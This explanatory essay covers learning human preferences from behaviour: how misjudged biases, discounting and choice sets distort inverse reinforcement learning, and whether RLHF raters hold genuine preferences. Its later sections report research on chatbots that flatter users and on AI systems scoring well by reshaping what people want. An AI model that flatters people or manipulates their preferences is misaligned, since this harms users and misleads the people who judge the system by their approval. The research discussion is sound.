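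When delays are long, a small error in the assumed discount factor can greatly change the inferred value of even a modest reward. Suppose a saver is only just willing to give up 1,000 today for a pension payment in 30 years. If their yearly discount factor is 0.97, the payment will be worth about 2,500 to them when it arrives. If it is 0.96, the figure is about 3,400, more than a third higher.

Human impatience may not fit any single discount factor. People who discount hyperbolically, like Alice on her way past the donut shop, change their minds as a reward gets closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an observer generally can't identify the best policy for such people from their behaviour, even with the right behavioural model. Which policy is best is also unclear, because Alice's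 preferences at the start of her walk differ from her preferences at the donut shop door.

### One unknown number

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a worst case of their own. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the observer's model, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person hugely overvalues the exact actions the observer happened to record, which isn't how real people's biases work.

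They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition:

average squared error in rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

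The divergence measures how differently the two distribute probability over actions, and c measures how strongly the choices point to one reward function. A better model then lowers the upper limit on the error. The condition can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid on which going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also show how the divergence depends on particular biases, but their upper limits on it can be loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula allows a divergence of about 4.4. A person who always took an action to which the model assigned a 1.2% probability would be within that limit.

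Their experiments are better evidence that ordinary biases cause only limited errors in the inferred preferences. In three small grid mazes, simulated people chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, with lava on the way. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The inferred value of the goal became gradually less accurate as the bias grew. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from how a simulated pilot flew.

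Ten real people also played the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the observer different models of how they play, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The error in the inferred preferences shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

In all of these tests, the observer had to infer a single number within a known range. There was no second reward that could grow to cancel the first, so the park problem couldn't arise. Skalse and Abate similarly object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the plain distance between reward functions, because that distance can be tiny even when the two functions reward opposite behaviour.

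### A mistake that the observer understands

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events.

The main test used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. When the observer knew the person's bias exactly and saw 30 steps, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses could make the inference more accurate than for a perfectly rational person. Moderately strong optimism helped most.

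A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge and has one of four levels of concern for speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much they care about speed, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead will swerve off the road to overtake if they care enough about it. The probabilities below are typical values calculated from the reported scores.

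| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Probability the observer gives to the true reward function |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The observer started at 25%, so the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing. Random errors can help an observer in the same way.

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated all the biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences were often worse than the initial guess. In one maze, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The observer concluded that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more than the nearby one.

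The observer often did much better than with the Boltzmann model even when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. The same was true when it assumed steep discounting of the future but the person actually planned only a few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues measured average performance over modest rewards and short paths, so their result is compatible with the theorem about discount factors. Assuming a slightly wrong discount factor can be disastrous in principle and still work much better on average than ignoring impatience.

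### Options the person never considered

An observer may understand how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging, although a cheaper, larger bag is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

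Freedman and colleagues tested five versions of this mistake on four 20-by-20 grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best path on their own list, and a robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The losses are relative to a robot that knew the person's list, so a negative loss means the mistake helped.

| Did the person consider the best path? | The robot's list | Average loss |
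| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Missing some paths, with others added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Missing some paths, with others added | 2.06 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In these cases, the person had considered only bad paths and took the least bad, which was the worst path on the robot's list. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of what they actually wanted.

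The first two rows cancel because, if the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the lists turns the loss into an equal gain. This mistake therefore does no harm on average when each list is equally likely to be the person's. But these lists were random, and real people overlook things for reasons. In a further test, the person took "goal" to mean "finish", so they considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot inferred their preferences as if they had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava, and the loss was 0.67.

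Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because this makes the last row less likely. A long list wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot's error was to include a bag that the shopper hadn't seen.

### Which human biases do the damage

The theorems and the simulations mostly allow for different errors. Skalse and Abate consider the worst outcome for any true rewards. Hong and colleagues allow natural biases but only one unknown reward, and Chan and colleagues average over small sets of moderate rewards. An observer can expect moderate errors to do moderate harm if they know the type of bias, the rewards have known limits and the consequences come soon. Without those conditions, the theorems give no useful guarantee.

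Ordinary carelessness is the human error that distorts inferred preferences least. If people are equally careless in every situation, their carelessness only changes the model's temperature parameter. If they are more careless when they are tired, the observer may misjudge how strong their preferences are, but can still identify the best option as long as people choose it most often. The biases in the table can lead the observer to identify the wrong option as best.

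| Bias | What the observer gets wrong | When it can reverse the inferred preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temptation and impatience | The discount factor, or a pull towards one option | When the pull exceeds the difference in value, or large consequences come later |
| Misjudging or misweighting probabilities | What the person expects to happen | When the possible outcomes differ a lot |
| Overlooking options or misreading the rules | What the person was choosing between | When they missed something better |
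| Anchoring on a prize or an earlier price | How the person produces an answer | When the options are close in value |

Most anomalies that economists have studied belong in this table. People who treat an 80% chance as if it were 60% behave as if they held false beliefs about the odds. A student who asks $3 for a $2 card because of a game-form misconception is choosing between payments that the sale doesn't offer. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets had almost equal average payoffs, and the students overpriced the long shots by several dollars, so an observer who treats the prices as true valuations could easily rank the bets wrongly. Anchoring did less harm in the social security experiment, where nearly everyone still valued the keyboard above the trackball.

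An observer who can interact with people may be able to identify their biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether anyone can identify a person's bias from behaviour, and proposes tests that alter the rewards the person receives. It includes a formula for how long a test must run to reach a chosen level of confidence.

Inconsistent preferences can also mislead the observer when there is no identifiable bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains an invented example in which a question has four possible answers, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. The Boltzmann formula gives each answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. On average, the log-odds of people's choices favour a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting scores rank a and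 b lower.

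## What happens when AI systems learn from people who have not formed a preference?

A behavioural model can be wrong about how a preference produces a choice and still be right that the preference exists. But when a company pays someone to compare two answers to a question they have never thought about, it is doubtful that the person has a preference at all. Developers train many language models on judgements of this kind.

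### How a language model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Horter and colleagues tried to protect from biased answers, starts with raters comparing pairs of answers to a prompt. A program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, usually with the Boltzmann formula and β set to 1. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, including on prompts no rater has seen.

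*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind this method: each rater has a preference between the answers, the task captures it, and combining many raters' judgements recovers the truth when they disagree. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adds that the method treats judgements from different people and settings as interchangeable, so one judgement per pair of answers seems enough. But developers can't tell from one judgement whether the rater would have chosen the other answer a day later.

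Raters may also be applying someone else's preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions, said they were training the model on their own preferences, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater who passes this test may apply the instructions consistently without having a view of their own.

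### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person rated the same reply more than once.

| Kind of answer | Example | Scores | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it little weight |
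| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

They found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as no attitude, 14 as constructed, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general, since the researchers looked only at contradictions. The classification also depends on their judgement. They put every contradiction about a greeting under "no attitude" because they couldn't think of a reason to care about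 one.

They propose four tests of consistency. A rater should give similar answers when the same question is asked at different times, in different words, or with the options in a different order. The rater should also take similar positions on different questions about the same value.

The wording test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. But the average ratings for that pair also differed, at 80 and 65, while the averages for the other two pairs were almost identical. The raters may have seen a real difference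 between the reactor requests that the researchers missed.

### What removing inconsistent raters did

The paper claims that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. But according to its appendix, the raters were split at the median, and 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

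For the verdicts, Li and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. On 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority from panels drawn from all raters. Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, or from leaving some requests out of the calculation. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline requests, for which a small change in ratings can easily reverse a majority.

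A bigger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. Nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice, so the researchers used a substitute:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within one topic / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

Suppose five requests about privacy range from how to hide one's own address to how to find a stranger's. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same scores a week later. Another gives all five 80 without reading closely. By this measure, the careless rater is perfectly consistent. The careful rater's scores are no better than random if they vary as much within the topic as across topics. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at different levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary somewhat within a topic.

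This may help explain why the "consistent" raters were also stricter. Someone who condemns everything on a sensitive topic gets a low inconsistency score and a high average. The analysis shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but not that the remaining raters had more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Can a consistent rater lack a preference?

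A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass tests of whether choices stay the same across time, wording and order. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also miss people who misread the criterion, such as someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an irrelevant number influenced the first price people gave, but their prices still stayed in sensible proportion to one another.

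Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and in 91% of them the rater didn't object. One rater chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, even though it said Lucifer was a planet.

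Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct their preferences. But the raters couldn't see both answers while they wrote, so they may have had a preference and forgotten the text. Some defended the answer they had originally chosen without reporting the swap. The experiment is better evidence that raters' explanations are unreliable than that raters had no preferences.

Inconsistency doesn't prove that a preference is missing either. A person who picks one answer 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, will make the same choice both times in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of repeated comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar rate for weak preferences. Ten people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer 59% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better", and 74%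 of the time when they had called it "much better". But only 29 preferences were weak, so 59% is also compatible with guessing.

The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences for their model, which left 291 of 673. A filter like this can exaggerate what people want. Suppose that of 100 raters, 30 find A much better, 30 find A slightly better, 30 find B slightly better and 10 find B much better. Overall, 60% favour A, so A's score should be 0.41 higher than B's. Among the strong preferences alone, 75% favour A, and the gap in scores grows to 1.10. A model trained only on those would give A far more weight against other things, although most people hardly mind which they get.

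### Changing one's mind about who gets a kidney

The best evidence on unstable moral judgements comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025). They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including life expectancy gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session with the details rearranged. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks and passed every attention check.

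On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If someone does this 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers to the same question have a 32% chance of disagreeing. Answers were less stable when each patient had more in their favour, and when the person answering took more factors into account. So a developer who keeps only stable raters may exclude people who find the choice hard because they see several sides of it, and be left with those who decide by one or two simple rules.

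Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Nearly half of the participants (196) answered the repeated questions fairly consistently and came to rely on fewer factors over time. Plott might say that practice was helping them discover what they cared about, but they may equally have got tired and stopped reading everything. We can't tell which from their choices alone. Nobody received a kidney, so the participants also had no outcome to learn from.

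Another 153 people were unstable in their answers and in the weights they seemed to give each factor. Models trained on one person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable group. In three out of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew as people answered more questions after training. A system that learns only once from someone like this will therefore gradually stop matching their choices, but whether it should follow the new choices depends on why they changed. The participants were members of the public answering hypothetical questions, and doctors or patients might be steadier.

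### Do people learn their preferences from the system?

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that interacting with an AI system helps to form the preferences that the system then learns. Their premises are that people have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, that these change over time, and that people form them partly through what they do and the tools they use. In their model, a person's next preferences depend on their current preferences and beliefs, the system's actions, and how it presents information. A system can therefore score well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want, and their later approval is not enough to tell which happened.

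Kanwal and Tran cite other people's experiments rather than running their own. In one, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw, and the emotions in the users' own posts shifted. In another, people who left Facebook before an election became less polarised. These experiments show that platforms affect moods and opinions, which isn't quite the same as forming preferences.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, even if they had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations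 turned personal.

This fits Kanwal and Tran's argument, but it also fits Plott's, because someone who had never confided in a chatbot may have discovered that they liked doing so.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) provides evidence that is harder to explain as discovery. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that were more or less eager to form a relationship, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet over the month people grew sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness increased more with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the final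 week, when they were about to lose access.

If people had been discovering a single preference, their liking for the chatbot and attachment to it should have risen or fallen together. An observer who relied on the liking ratings would conclude that the relationship-seeking versions were losing their appeal, while one who relied on people's sadness might conclude the opposite. Ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness stayed about the same, so not every judgement changes with exposure.

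*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) shows how a feedback loop could begin. Most participants preferred a chatbot that flattered them because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Training on such choices would produce more flattery, which people might then get used to.

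A full test would give each of several groups its own AI system, which would learn from that group's members. If preferences became more similar within groups but drifted apart between them, as prices did in Tufano's vinegar markets, the systems would be shaping what people want.

Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, measured against a baseline that people would have to choose. They also want the person to endorse the result afterwards. But the person would judge by preferences that the system had helped to form, so endorsement is a weak safeguard without the limit.

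### Rating work and the conditions for discovery

Plott and Binmore expect people to choose coherently only when they have had practice, feedback and adequate incentives, and Binmore adds that the task must be simple. The table compares these conditions with ordinary rating work.

| Condition | What raters usually have | What a designer could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice | Many comparisons, but few that are alike | Repeated items and sets of similar questions |
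| Feedback on consequences | No news of what happened to anyone who followed the answer | A chance to run the code or try the advice before judging it |
| Stakes | The same pay whatever they pick | Questions from their own lives, and bonuses where there is a known right answer |
| A simple task | Two answers, but several standards to weigh at once | Separate questions about accuracy, tone and harm |

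Some of this is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and regular audits because raters' standards drift. But repeating items only measures instability, and the kidney study shows that people can make hundreds of choices without those choices becoming stable.

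Stakes are harder to provide. A bonus for the right answer works if the question has one, as it did with the $2 card. If there is no right answer, the designer could pay raters for agreeing with each other, but the raters would then try to predict the majority. Personal relevance doesn't fully solve the problem either, since people who compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions still changed sides in about a third of cases.

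Training raters also carries a risk. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the interface and the training can change the preferences people express even when the underlying reward stays the same. This influence helps if people have misunderstood the task, but if they have no preference yet, the designer may be teaching them one and then recording it as theirs.

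Designers neglect feedback more often than any other condition, though it is the one they can most often improve. A rater can cook two recipes or follow two travel plans and then say which was better. This isn't possible for rare, novel or irreversible choices. A person deciding whether to have a risky operation can't try both options, and they learn how it turned out too late to use what they learned. Someone allocating kidneys may eventually hear how the chosen patient did, but never how the other patient would have done with the same kidney. Nobody has any experience with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

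Designers can still explain the odds to people, check that they understand, and let them talk to patients who have had the operation. These steps correct mistakes about the options and reduce bad forecasts, but they don't provide the repeated trials that Plott and Binmore both require.

### What a weak preference is still worth

A developer could reply that this matters less than it seems, because a reward model doesn't need any single rater to be reliable. If each rater picks the better answer only 55% of the time, a majority of 100 will be right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that random halves of its data agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1.

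The calculation assumes that raters make their errors independently. If the wording leads each rater to pick the worse answer 55% of the time, a majority of 1,000 will be wrong 99.9% of the time, and random halves of the data will still agree. High reliability shows only that another group would give the same answers to the same questions in the same setting.

Weak preferences also seem to strongly affect what a reward model learns. Wu trained models after reversing 30% of the labels. The models still learned most of what they otherwise would have when the reversed pairs had the clearest difference in score, but learned almost nothing useful when the reversed pairs had the closest scores. Developers who discard close comparisons may therefore lose valuable information, but those who keep them rely on the judgements that raters are most likely to get wrong.

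Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the developer's reply. They say that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a measurable weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. Whether the training is useful depends on what the contexts are. Suppose a person wants short answers at work and long ones at home, and 70% of their comparisons happen at work. A reward model that ignores context will favour short answers everywhere, even at home, but one that records context can learn both preferences. If the person's choice depends on which answer appeared first, however, the model should ignore the order. Deciding which differences between contexts to respect requires the same kind of judgement Bernheim and Rangel needed to decide which of Joe's cafeteria visits to count.

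How strong a preference needs to be also depends on what the system will do with it. If 55% of raters favour one way of wording a recipe, a chatbot can use it and nobody loses much, but 55% is a poor reason to recommend an irreversible treatment to a particular patient. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a system should keep more of a person's options open the less certain it is about what they want. A chatbot can often do this by asking another question or explaining both choices, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose who receives it.
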